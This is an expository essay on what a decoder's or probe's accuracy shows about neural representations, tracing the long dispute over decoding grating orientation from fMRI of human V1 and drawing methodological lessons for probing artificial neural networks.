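# Does a probe's decoding accuracy show that a network encodes a feature? Lessons from fMRI orientation decoding

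## What a decoder's accuracy measures and what it is taken to show

Neural decoding is a method for studying what information brain activity carries. Researchers record activity while a person looks at pictures or performs a task, then train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to predict, for example, which picture the person saw from the recording alone. This classifier is called a decoder. When researchers apply the same method to the internal activity of an artificial neural network, they call the classifier a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the method to neuroscience in the early 2000s; it reached machine learning around 2016. In both fields, the result is usually a single number, the share of labels the classifier gets right.

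One long dispute over what decoding accuracy means concerns a simple stimulus, a pattern of stripes. A decoder can predict the orientation of the stripes from an fMRI scan of human visual cortex, although the scanner seems far too coarse to detect it. The source of the signal also matters to people who train probes, because they draw conclusions about networks from accuracy in much the same way.

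### Recordings and classifiers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. At each moment it gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue typically 2 to 4 mm on a side. Estimates of the number of neurons in a voxel differ widely. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, put it at about 40,000 for a 3 mm voxel in visual cortex. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which would mean over a million in the same voxel if grey matter filled it. The experiments with stripes concern the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. V1 maps the visual field, so neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring points of cortex. Neurons that respond most strongly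 to the same edge orientation cluster in orientation columns, patches less than a millimetre across. The columns repeat every 0.5 to 1 mm, according to *Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018). An ordinary voxel therefore covers the whole range of orientations, and one would expect it to respond about equally to all of them.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in successive layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function; the result is the unit's activation. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which corresponds to the pattern of voxel values in a scan. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a separate list of activations for each token. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*,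 points out that researchers can observe every unit of a network exactly and alter any of them at will, which they cannot do with a brain. Recording the activations therefore does not blur any finer pattern, as a scan might.

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a simple case in which a person views two striped gratings of different orientation over many trials. If the region of interest has N voxels, each trial yields a point in N-dimensional space. A linear decoder multiplies each voxel's value by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one label if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other if it does not. The threshold corresponds to a flat boundary in the space. Training adjusts the weights so that this boundary separates the labelled trials as well as possible.

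Decoding from a network works the same way. In Belinkov's notation (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021), a model *f* turns an input *x* into a prediction, *f_l(x)* is its activity at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to some property *z*. For example, the model might judge whether a text is positive or negative, and *z* might be each word's part of speech. The model stays fixed while the probe trains, and in this example the model was never trained to label parts of speech.

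### What the usual checks rule out

A linear decoder has one weight per voxel, often more weights than there are trials, so it can separate patterns of pure noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn that accuracy on the training trials can be high even if the responses contain no information about the stimulus. Researchers therefore test the decoder on trials it was not trained on, usually by using each part of the data in turn as the test set and averaging the results. A decoder that had only fitted the noise in its training trials would perform near chance on the test trials.

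The held-out accuracy must then be compared with the accuracy of guessing, which averages 50% with two equally frequent labels and 20% with five. The baseline is higher when labels are unequal, since a probe that answers "noun" every time scores 70% on a text in which 70% of the words are nouns. With few trials, guessing can also score well above its average. Someone who tosses a coin for each of 20 two-way trials will get 14 or more right about 6 times in 100. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports Combrisson and Jerbi's finding that classifiers can reach 70% on small two-way data sets whose labels are uninformative.

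A permutation test measures this kind of luck. In *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex*, an fMRI study of attention, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training trials, retrained the decoder, and tested it on correctly labelled trials. They did this 1,000 times. The resulting accuracies show what a decoder achieves when labels and activity have no connection, and the real accuracy counts as significant if it is higher than 95% of them. A modest accuracy can be significant, because the aim is to detect information rather than to predict well. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, an fMRI study of two macaques, a decoder used activity in one animal's V1 to distinguish two orientations with 66.1% accuracy, which was highly significant.

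A label is decodable if a classifier can predict it above chance on data it was not trained on. Neither held-out testing nor a permutation test shows why the classifier succeeds. Suppose the gratings of one orientation were also slightly brighter. Brightness would then be a confound, a property other than the target feature that differs between the labelled classes and can support decoding. Held-out testing would not expose the confound, because the held-out gratings would have the same difference in brightness. The permutation test would also come out significant, because shuffling the labels would break their link with brightness as well as their link with orientation.

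### One figure, three claims

Researchers cite decoding accuracy to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the label is decodable. A stronger claim is that the system encodes the feature, which means that its internal activity varies with the feature itself, and not only with something that accompanies the feature in the test set. A still stronger claim is that the system uses the feature, which means that its outputs depend causally on what it encodes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar range in how several disciplines use the word "representation". Some researchers apply it to any internal state that carries information, some only where the information is useful or in a usable format, and some only where the system uses the information. Two people who accept the same data can therefore disagree about whether a brain area "represents"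 orientation.

A label can be decoded from a system that does not encode it. Suppose a light sensor registers only the overall brightness of a picture, and nothing about species. The pictures are 100 photographs of cats, 80 from dim rooms and 20 from sunny gardens, and 100 photographs of dogs with the proportions reversed. A decoder that answers "dog" whenever the reading is high gets 160 of the 200 right, or 80%, and will do about as well on new photographs from the same source. If half of each animal's photographs came from dim rooms and half from sunny gardens, accuracy would drop to 50%. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports the same effect in probes, which scored above 50% on representations that lacked the target feature but contained a correlated one, and scored higher as the correlation grew.

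Su and Zhang (2026) define encoding less strictly in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. They count a representation as encoding a variable whenever the two share enough mutual information, meaning that knowing one sufficiently reduces uncertainty about the other. The light sensor could meet that standard for species, but neuroscientists who ask whether V1 encodes orientation mean more than shared information.

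Su and Zhang also give a minimal example of a system that holds information it does not use. Its internal state consists of two independent numbers, *M* and *Z*, and its output depends only on the sign of *Z*. A decoder can read off *M* perfectly, but changing *M* never affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes something close to this in trained vision networks that count objects. Probes recovered the count accurately from the final-layer tokens for the objects (each token represents a patch of the image), but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, the replacement did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

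Human vision offers a looser parallel. In an fMRI experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, Williams and colleagues decoded a shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. For the later area, but not the early ones, the decoder's success depended on whether the person had answered correctly. This suggests, but does not prove, that behaviour draws only on the later area's activity.

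### Two ways to misread a success

A researcher can be right that a system encodes a feature but wrong about the scale or mechanism. Two groups decoded orientation from V1 in 2005. An early explanation was that each voxel happened to contain slightly more columns tuned to some orientations than to others, and that the decoder pooled these small random imbalances. Other researchers proposed a coarse-scale bias, an orientation preference that changes smoothly over centimetres of cortex. One such bias is radial: voxels respond most to orientations that point towards the centre of gaze. If the decoder relies on a coarse-scale bias, V1 does encode orientation, but the decoder's accuracy is not evidence about columns. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, found a coarse map of orientation preference after compensating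 for a signal that arises at the edge of the stimulus.

Researchers can make the same mistake about the format of a representation. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the binary form of numbers was decoded from their decimal features. The two notations map onto each other systematically, so successful decoding in terms of one notation does not show that the system uses that notation.

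A more damaging mistake is to credit the target feature when the decoder relies on another property that accompanies the label, as it did with the light sensor. With stripes, that other property may come from the window in which the experimenter shows them. De Lange and Ekman note that the window's effects could produce activity that resembles orientation tuning even in neurons that do not process orientation. To the extent that this happens, accuracy does not support the claim about encoding.

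The claim may still be true. Long before fMRI decoding, single-cell recordings had shown that V1 neurons respond selectively to oriented edges. Stripes are a good test of the method because researchers already know the right answer from this other evidence, so they can check whether a decoder reaches it for the wrong reason.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from decoding to representation the decoder's dictum. The dictum says that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie and colleagues define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, so the dictum treats decodability as strong evidence of both encoding and use. They think the dictum is false but that working scientists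 rely on it. One of their examples is a remark in one of the 2005 orientation papers that the approach might extend to "many types of mental content".

Their reconstruction of the case for the dictum starts from two premises that they regard as fairly uncontroversial:

- Decoding reveals information latent in neural activity. If patterns differ reliably between conditions, they carry information about the conditions.
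- If the brain holds information in a code spread over many neurons, some procedure must be able to decode it. Otherwise it would not be a code.

These do not yet yield the dictum, because what a classifier finds in a scan need not be what the brain represents. Two further premises have to close the gap:

- A state represents what it carries information about, where this means the events that reliably cause it, provided that its format suits it to pass the information on.
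- Linear classifiers are biologically plausible. They resemble the brain's own way of reading out its signals closely enough to stand in for it.

Ritchie and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that information at least partly determines what a state represents, but they dispute that a linear classifier can stand in for the brain.

There is a serious defence of that idea, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas supply most of it. A neuron can, roughly speaking, add up weighted inputs, so a single downstream neuron with enough connections could extract in one step whatever a linear decoder extracts. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit". Not all information in a signal is explicit. Retinal signals, for example, contain the information that distinguishes cats from dogs, but it is so tangled that no flat boundary separates the two categories. A linear decoder can still use retinal responses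 to tell one particular photograph of a cat from one of a dog, since any two images differ. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore ask for a harder test, in which the decoder trains on some cats and dogs and then classifies others. Held-out testing also makes the method err on the safe side, because wrong assumptions about the data lower a decoder's accuracy rather than raise it. Even so, they conclude that decoding results only weakly constrain theories of what a region computes.

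Defenders of the dictum concede that nonlinear classifiers cannot stand in for the brain, because a powerful enough one can extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. Given any difference between two conditions, some weighted sum stands a good chance of detecting it, and nothing in the training favours the difference that the brain uses. They cite Seymour and colleagues, who reported decoding accuracies for motion of 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+, although most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 do. Ranking the two areas by accuracy would therefore wrongly identify V1 as the one more responsive to motion direction. Failure to decode a feature doesn't show that the information is absent, either. Dubois and colleagues found face areas in the macaque brain where single neurons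 distinguish individual faces but fMRI decoders cannot.

De-Wit and colleagues describe a further, anatomical difficulty. A decoder often uses voxels from the whole of V1, but each point in V2, the next stage of processing, samples only a small region of V1. It is doubtful that any neuron in V2 could compute the decoder's weighted sum. The decoder's accuracy therefore does not show that the rest of the cortex can get the same information from V1.

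Both camps accept that held-out accuracy shows a statistical link between activity and label. They disagree about how much more it shows when the decoder is restricted to being linear, and the critics have the stronger argument. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the activity, which can extract a difference in brightness as easily as a difference in orientation, so linearity doesn't establish which property the decoder reads out. Testing on new pictures of cats and dogs helps only if species and brightness are no longer linked in those pictures.

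Ritchie and colleagues do not think that a correlation between the decoder's performance and a person's is enough to settle the question, since a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the person relies on. They would rather use the structure of the activity, together with a psychological model, to predict behaviour. In two studies by Carlson, Ritchie and others, people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay farther from the decoder's boundary, as a standard model of perceptual decisions predicts. Ritchie and colleagues call this a step forward but not yet sufficient.

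Much of the argument carries over to networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ritchie and colleagues for the point that a decodable variable may play no part in producing behaviour, and asks researchers who study networks to distinguish decodability from use. The appeal to linear read-out is arguably weaker for language networks than for the brain, because most steps from layer to layer are nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues observe, and a linear probe does not imitate them faithfully. A more flexible probe can memorise arbitrary labels, a problem that control tasks address. Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable more easily than neuroscientists can test this in a brain, because they can change an activation and watch the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using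 probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

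## Decoding orientation from V1 and reanalyses of the source of the signal

Two papers in the May 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* reported that a decoder could predict the orientation of striped gratings from fMRI scans of human visual cortex. Kamitani and Tong's *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* used gratings in eight orientations, and Haynes and Rees used gratings that participants could not consciously see. Both papers, and a commentary by Boynton in the same issue, suggested that the signal came from random irregularities in the layout of the orientation columns. Other groups spent more than a decade testing this explanation by reanalysing recordings and making new ones.

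### The experiment with eight orientations

Kamitani and Tong scanned four people in 16-second blocks. During each block, a ring of black and white stripes flashed on and off every 250 ms. The stripes shifted sideways at random from flash to flash, so the brightness at any one point on the screen gave no information about their orientation. Each person saw eight orientations, spaced 22.5° apart, 20 to 24 times each.

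The voxels measured 3 mm on a side. Kamitani and Tong averaged each voxel's response over each block and gave the decoder 400 voxels from V1 and the neighbouring area V2. The decoder had eight linear detectors, one per orientation, which each computed a weighted sum of the voxel responses. It chose the orientation whose detector had the largest sum. They always tested the decoder on a run of blocks left out of its training.

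The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° for the four people, compared with 52.8° for guessing. Most mistakes fell on a neighbouring orientation, even though the training treated the eight orientations as unrelated categories. Similar orientations must therefore have produced similar patterns of activity. The patterns were also stable over time. For two people, the researchers trained the decoder on one day's scans and tested it on scans from another day. The error was 18.9° across a gap of 31 days and 21.7° across 40 days, less than 1.1° worse than within a single session.

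Kamitani and Tong checked several confounds. One was that people might move their eyes slightly along the stripes, which would change activity across the whole visual cortex. To test this, they showed independent gratings on the left and right of the screen. Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field, and its activity predicted the orientation of the grating on that side with 96.1% accuracy, but of the grating on its own side with only 54.9% (chance was 50%). Eye movements would have affected both hemispheres. Decoding was at chance in parts of V1 and V2 that the ring did not stimulate, and equalising the average activity of the patterns made no difference.

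Kamitani and Tong also tested a linear decoder on the grating images themselves. It could not identify orientation from the pixels, but it could after they passed the pixels through simulated orientation filters and a threshold, which roughly imitate V1 neurons. They concluded that the voxels carried orientation-dependent responses and not just a blurred copy of the image. For the same reason, they warned against nonlinear decoders, which could learn such filters and decode orientation from voxels that had no orientation selectivity. The pixel test rules out a simple brightness confound, but it does not show the scale at which orientation-dependent responses vary across the cortex.

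After training on single gratings, the decoder could also predict which of two overlapping gratings a person was attending to, with accuracy approaching 80% when it used 800 voxels from V1 to V4. The image was the same whichever grating the person attended to, so attention must have shifted the activity towards the pattern for the attended orientation. This conclusion does not depend on what made the patterns differ, or at what scale.

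### Uneven sampling of columns

Kamitani and Tong thought the decoder pooled small random imbalances between the columns in each voxel. Blood vessels could create similar imbalances in a voxel's signal even if the columns were perfectly regular, because the vessels may draw more of their signal from some columns than others.

*Spatial smoothing hurts localization but not information* (Kamitani and Sawahata, 2010) uses a simple calculation to show that these imbalances need not average out in a large voxel. If a voxel contains *M* cells, each equally likely to prefer stimulus 1 or stimulus 2, the number that prefer stimulus 1, *M₁*, has a variance of *M*/4. The voxel's signal is the difference between the two groups, 2*M₁* − *M*, which has a variance of *M* and so a typical size of √*M*. If the noise is independent across cells, the total noise also grows as √*M*, so the signal-to-noise ratio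 stays the same as the voxel grows. Noise that all the cells share, such as a fluctuation in blood flow, would instead grow in proportion to *M* and swamp the imbalance in a large voxel.

Kamitani and Tong tested their idea in a simulation. They arranged 100,000 columns in a line and sampled them with 100 voxels. On each trial they shifted the voxels at random, typically by a quarter of a voxel, to imitate the small head movements that remain in a scan. Decoding was poor when the preferred orientation changed by a constant amount from column to column. When they added random variation to each step, the decoder performed much as it had on the real scans. Without the simulated head movement, orientation could be decoded even from the regular columns, but they thought this could hardly matter in practice because the brain moves with every heartbeat.

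The simulation showed that irregular columns could produce the observed accuracy, but a different source could produce it too, so Kamitani and Tong also looked for evidence against a coarse-scale bias. When they coloured each voxel on a map of the cortex by the orientation it favoured, the colours looked scattered, and the pattern differed from person to person. To test specifically for a radial bias, they sorted the voxels into 16 groups by visual-field angle, which is the direction from the centre of gaze (up, down, left and so on) to the place where a stimulus drives the voxel. They then gave every group the same mean response in each block. In an analysis with 200 voxels, this raised the average error only from 22.7° to 26.7°. They concluded that a radial bias might account for a small part of the information and that local variation supplied most of it.

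This test can leave much of the radial information in the data, because voxels with the same visual-field angle may have radial preferences of different strengths. For example, two voxels in a group might respond to radial stripes at 3 units and 1 unit above their usual levels, and to stripes at right angles at 3 units and 1 unit below. Subtracting the group mean leaves +1 and −1 for the radial stripes, and −1 and +1 for the others. The decoder can still tell the two orientations apart, although the radial bias is the only source of information. The small rise in error is therefore weak evidence that the bias was unimportant.

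### Filtering the patterns by scale

A more general approach is to filter the scans. A low-pass filter smooths the activity pattern and keeps its broad variation, while a high-pass filter removes the broad variation and keeps the differences between nearby voxels. One might expect smoothing to ruin decoding if the decoder depends on columns, but to do little harm if it depends on a map that stretches across all of V1.

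Op de Beeck found that smoothing fMRI data in this way did not reduce decoding accuracy, which he took as evidence against a source finer than the voxels. He also found that smoothing made the patterns for repeated presentations of the same stimulus more alike. In his simulations this happened with a large-scale source but not with a small-scale one.

Kamitani and Sawahata replied that smoothing does not destroy information. Suppose two neighbouring voxels have the values 3 and 1, and smoothing replaces each with three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its neighbour's. The new values are 2.5 and 1.5. Smoothing has halved both the difference and the noise already in it, so a decoder can compensate by doubling the weight it gives to the difference. In general, smoothing multiplies the voxel pattern *x* by a matrix *K* to give *x′ = Kx*. If *K* has an inverse, a decoder that computes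 *wᵀx* on the original data can get exactly the same result from the smoothed data by computing *wᵀK⁻¹x′*. Gaussian smoothing of the kind Op de Beeck used is invertible, but filtering out all fine detail or merging voxels into larger ones is not.

Kamitani and Sawahata also responded to the simulations. Before analysing a scan, researchers correct for head movement by interpolating between voxels, which makes neighbouring voxels depend on each other. When Kamitani and Sawahata added small head movements and this correction to Op de Beeck's simulation, smoothing had much the same effect whether the source was small-scale or large-scale. Their reply convincingly removes an argument against columns, but it doesn't give a reason to think the signal comes from them.

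Swisher, Gatenby and colleagues (2010), in *Multiscale pattern analysis of orientation-selective activity in the primary visual cortex*, drew the opposite conclusion from filtering their data. They scanned human visual cortex at a resolution of 1 mm and found most of the orientation information at scales of millimetres, with only small contributions from biases that extended over more than about a centimetre. Smoothing lowered their decoder's accuracy, and the decoder still performed well above chance after they removed the broad variation. They inferred that the signal probably came from irregular columns and the blood vessels that supply them.

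Both halves of this argument assume that a coarse map produces only coarse variation in the scan. In *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption on a feature whose signal has a known source. They replaced the stripes with a pair of checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of the centre of gaze, and decoded the angle of the wedges. V1 maps the visual field, so a decoder can find the wedges' position without relying on irregular columns. Yet filtering affected position decoding in almost the same way as orientation decoding. Heavy smoothing reduced the accuracy of both, and both remained well above chance after high-pass filtering.

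Visual-field angle changes steadily across V1 and then reverses at the border with V2, so a plot of it along the cortex looks like a triangle wave, whose sharp corners contain high spatial frequencies as well as low ones. Dividing the folded cortex into voxels adds more fine detail. A high-pass filter therefore leaves some trace of the map, and heavy smoothing removes part of it. Freeman and colleagues also found that light smoothing slightly improved orientation decoding, presumably by averaging out noise, so whether smoothing seems to help or hurt depends partly on the amount.

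*Spatial band-pass filtering aids decoding musical genres from auditory cortex 7T fMRI* took a filtering analysis from earlier work on orientation and applied it to scans of people listening to music. Filtering had comparable effects on decoding musical genre from auditory cortex and orientation from V1, although the two areas have considerably different circuitry. A curve of accuracy against filter size is therefore evidently weak evidence about how the underlying neurons are arranged.

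### A map of radial preference

The filtering result showed only that Swisher and colleagues' data were compatible with a coarse map. Freeman and colleagues also looked for the map directly, with a method normally used to chart the visual field. Three of the researchers watched a grating in a ring between 4.5° and 9.5° from the centre of gaze. Every 24 seconds, its orientation stepped through 16 angles from 0° to 180°. A voxel that prefers one orientation will respond most strongly once per cycle, and the timing of that peak indicates which one. The researchers fitted a sinusoid with a 24-second period to each voxel's response and read the preferred orientation from its phase, after averaging clockwise and anticlockwise runs to cancel the delay in the blood response. They measured each voxel's visual-field angle in the same way, with the rotating wedges.

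The orientation preferences changed smoothly across V1 and tended to match the angle of the visual-field location each voxel responded to. For example, a voxel that responded to the area directly above the centre of gaze tended to prefer vertical stripes, which point towards the centre from there. The correlation between preferred orientation and visual-field angle was 0.52 across all three people, and 0.53, 0.40 and 0.65 individually. It was 0.78 among the half of the voxels with the clearest signals. This tendency to prefer orientations that point towards the centre of gaze is the radial bias that Kamitani and Tong had considered and played down.

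The map persisted under several changes:

- With the edges of the ring blurred over 5° of the visual field, the correlation was 0.36.
- With square-edged, finer stripes like those in Kamitani and Tong's experiment, it was 0.28.
- With gratings in random order instead of steady rotation, in one person, it was 0.20.

The map did not appear near the centre of gaze, though Freeman and colleagues noted that fMRI measurements are poor there. They tracked one person's eyes and found no relation between gaze and the orientation of the stripes.

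The response to a change in orientation was only a fifth as large as the response to the moving wedges, and they suggested that this was why earlier researchers had not seen the map. A decoder can pool a weak bias over many voxels, but a person looking at a coloured map needs a much clearer signal in each voxel. The scattered colours in Kamitani and Tong's maps may have been a coarse pattern hidden in noise.

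A map can exist without contributing to decoding, so Freeman and colleagues ran two further analyses on the orientation recordings. The decoder now had to choose among 16 orientations, so chance accuracy was 6.25%.

For the first analysis, they sorted the voxels by visual-field angle and averaged the responses within each group. Averaging over dozens of voxels from different places should cancel any random imbalance between columns. Decoding accuracy still stayed well above chance with groups up to 60° wide, when only three groups covered the 180° range. When they assigned the same voxels to groups at random, accuracy fell to chance as the groups grew. The coarse map was therefore sufficient for decoding.

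To find out whether the map was also necessary, they subtracted it. Let *y* be a voxel's response over time in the orientation experiment, and let *x* be a sinusoid whose phase matches the voxel's visual-field angle. The researchers computed the remainder

*r = y − (y·x / x·x) x*,

which has no component left that follows *x*. They allowed the strength of the radial preference to differ between voxels, so this procedure avoids the weakness in Kamitani and Tong's test. Before subtraction the decoder was right 54% of the time, and afterwards 20%.

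Some of that loss would occur whatever one subtracted. A sinusoid of random phase accounts, on average, for half the variance of another with the same period, so removing it also removes some genuine orientation signal. Freeman and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the phases between voxels, and accuracy fell only to 43%, compared with 20% when they subtracted the actual map. If each voxel's preference came from a chance excess of some columns, it would be unrelated to the voxel's place in the visual field, and subtracting the map should have reduced accuracy no more than subtracting random phases. Subtracting the map reduced accuracy far more, so the decoder must have relied heavily on the radial pattern.

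Freeman and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the map accounted for practically all of the decoding. They therefore had to explain why accuracy was still 20%, more than three times chance, after they subtracted the map. They argued that subtraction could not remove the map completely, because noise and small misalignments between sessions would make the measured visual-field angles slightly wrong. To estimate how much accuracy these errors would leave, they repeated the procedure on data from two participants who had done the wedge experiment twice. They added noise to the second session until its decoding accuracy matched the accuracy for orientation, subtracted the map measured in the first session, and decoded the position of the wedges from the remainder. Only the map could have supported decoding here, so any remaining accuracy must have come from imperfect subtraction. The 20%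 for orientation fell within the range they obtained, so they concluded that nothing other than the map contributed appreciably.

Kamitani and Tong had taken the transfer between days to show that the orientation signals were physiologically stable. Freeman and colleagues also argued that it made the columnar explanation unlikely, because a voxel would not cover exactly the same columns in two sessions, while the shift would barely affect a map several centimetres across. In their own data, one person's orientation preferences correlated at 0.69 between sessions. The argument has some force but is not decisive, because Kamitani and Tong put the misalignment between their sessions at less than 1 mm, and a 3 mm voxel that moves by 1 mm along one axis still covers two thirds of the same tissue.

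### The dispute over the baseline

The claim that nothing else contributed depends on the comparison with the wedges. *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding* (Pratte, Sy and colleagues, 2016) argued that this comparison was invalid. Swisher was a co-author, as was Tong, who had worked on the 2005 experiment.

They first repeated the procedure with four people and 3 mm voxels and got the same result. After they subtracted the map, orientation accuracy was 26%, no better than the baseline from the wedges. They then found that a typical voxel's response rose and fell smoothly as the grating turned, close to the sinusoid that the analysis subtracts. The response to the wedges had a narrower peak, because a wedge has hard edges and passes abruptly into and out of the part of the visual field that a voxel covers. A narrow peak also contains harmonics, which are sinusoids at two,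 three and more times the basic frequency. Subtracting the basic sinusoid leaves these harmonics in place, and they also indicate where the wedge is.

The decoder could therefore still find the wedges even if the subtraction were perfect, which made the baseline too high. Orientation accuracy after subtraction could match this baseline and still reflect information from a source other than the radial map.

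Pratte and colleagues corrected the problem in two ways. They subtracted the second and third harmonics from the wedge data along with the basic sinusoid, which lowered the baseline. In a separate experiment, they kept the original analysis but faded the edges of the wedges to weaken the harmonics. In both cases, orientation accuracy was now significantly above the baseline.

They also objected that the rotation was too fast. The blood response takes several seconds to rise and fall, so it weakens fast changes more than slow ones. In a 24-second cycle, a voxel with one preferred orientation responds once every 24 seconds. A voxel with two, which irregular columns might well produce, would respond about every 12 seconds, and one with three about every 8. Freeman and colleagues had seen no sign of voxels with several peaks, but their design would have hidden them. Pratte and colleagues slowed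 the rotation to 72 seconds per cycle, so that even three peaks would be 24 seconds apart. They kept the hard-edged wedges and the original analysis, and orientation accuracy again exceeded the baseline.

| Change to Freeman and colleagues' procedure | *p*-values for individual participants | Group *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | .82, .73, .86, .20 | .81 |
| Harmonics subtracted from the wedge data | below .001 for three, .10 for one | below .001 |
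| Wedges with faded edges | .03, .004, .012 | below .001 |
| Rotation slowed from 24 to 72 seconds | .014, .002, .008, .30 | below .001 |

The *p*-values in the table test whether orientation accuracy after subtraction was higher than the wedge baseline. The samples were small, and the paper reports their sizes inconsistently. The methods list four participants for the faded wedges and three for the slow rotation, but the results reverse these numbers. Still, three different corrections led to the same outcome, and each addressed a stated flaw in the original comparison.

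In the last experiment, Pratte and colleagues dropped the rotation and returned to 16-second blocks, with gratings much like Kamitani and Tong's. They measured how four people's voxels responded to orientations drawn from the whole range, then fitted each voxel's responses with a flat line, curves with one peak, and sums of two and three cosines, which allow two or three peaks. Because more complex curves always fit the existing data better, they compared the fits using criteria that penalise needless complexity. By one such criterion, about a third of V1 voxels were best described by a single peak, and most of the rest by two or three. The researchers also fitted the curves to all but one run and predicted the responses in the remaining run. The two-cosine curve predicted responses better than the single cosine in 95% of voxels, but adding a third cosine improved the prediction in only 51%.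 A decoder built on the two-cosine curves also made smaller errors than one built on single-peaked curves.

These results refute the claim that the radial map was the only source, but they are less informative about what the other source was, because a coarse bias need not be radial. Some researchers had found that V1 as a whole responds more to horizontal and vertical stripes than to oblique ones, and that preference alone would give every voxel two peaks, 90° apart. Pratte and colleagues argued against coarse explanations by pointing out that voxels with complex tuning occurred throughout the visual areas, not only near the centre of gaze or at the edges of the stimulus. This counts against a bias confined to one of those places but doesn't exclude one that extends over the whole area. A general preference for horizontal and vertical would put the extra peaks at the same orientations everywhere,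 so one test would be to check whether they do, or whether they vary at random between neighbouring voxels.

Pratte and colleagues wrote that the signal had several sources and that researchers had yet to determine how much each contributed. They did not say that it came mainly from columns. They also agreed with Freeman and colleagues that the radial bias contributed to decoding, since subtracting it clearly lowered accuracy in their data as well.

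### Neighbouring voxels, smaller voxels and a second feature

Neighbouring voxels should prefer similar orientations if preferences follow a smooth map, but should often differ if preferences come from random sampling of columns. Several groups used this difference to look for a fine-scale contribution to the signal.

*fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* divided V1 into as many as 36 patches and subtracted each patch's average response from its voxels. Decoding accuracy did not change significantly. With a 1 mm high-pass filter, accuracy was 60.0%, which was still highly significant. The earlier objections apply here too, because high-pass filtering leaves traces of a coarse map and subtracting an average leaves differences in the strength of the bias within a patch.

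*Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence that a smooth map of the whole area cannot fully explain orientation decoding. Within a small patch of V1, some 2 mm voxels reliably preferred the opposite orientation to others. The two kinds were intermingled, and either kind alone was enough to decode orientation. Differences in the strength of a single radial preference cannot easily explain this, since they would make some voxels respond more weakly than others without reversing their preference. Columns are the obvious alternative, though a vein carrying blood from a more distant part of the map could also make a voxel differ from its neighbours.

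Kim and Shmuel avoided the difficulty with veins by reanalysing scans of cats made with an injected contrast agent that removes the contribution of large vessels. They presented the work at Freeman, Merriam and Konkle's 2013 symposium *Decoding and the spatial scale of cortical organization*. The original voxels measured 0.156 mm across the surface of the cortex, small enough to resolve the cat's columns, which repeat every 1.0 to 1.4 mm. Kim and Shmuel merged them into voxels of up to 3 mm and could still decode orientation above chance. They then filtered the data to isolate either local irregularities or broad variation, and could decode orientation from both, slightly better from the local irregularities. They concluded that irregular columns can contribute to decoding at low resolution and that large vessels are not essential. At the same symposium, Merriam reported work with Freeman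 and Heeger that included spiral stimuli, and called the coarse map "the major, if not the only" source of information for decoding in humans.

Smaller voxels should help in humans as well. A voxel of 1 mm or less mixes fewer columns than one of 3 mm, so any columnar signal should become stronger, while a coarse bias should look the same at any resolution. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* reports no evidence of a columnar signal with 2 mm voxels and no change with 0.9 mm voxels. *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI at 0.6 mm resolution* (Olman, 2025) reports good recordings from 13 people, in whom about three quarters of the voxels in the regions of interest responded clearly to the gratings. But the orientation preferences of individual voxels were unreliable, differing between the first and second half of the session. The same data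 did show a radial bias.

This counts against the view that columns dominate the signal in ordinary scans, but it does not show that they contribute nothing. Small voxels give noisier measurements than large ones, and a decoder can use preferences too weak to be reliable in any single voxel. Pratte and colleagues also cite earlier high-resolution work that reported orientation columns in human V1.

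Decoding a second feature also suggests that decoders do not depend on columns. When researchers show a picture to only one eye, a decoder can tell from activity in the visual cortex which eye it was. Neurons that favour the same eye form their own columns in V1 but not in V2 or V3, so a decoder that depended on columns should identify the eye much better from V1. But decoders performed well above chance in all three areas, and their accuracy for the eye was not significantly lower in V2 and V3 than in V1. It also did not differ significantly from their accuracy for orientation.

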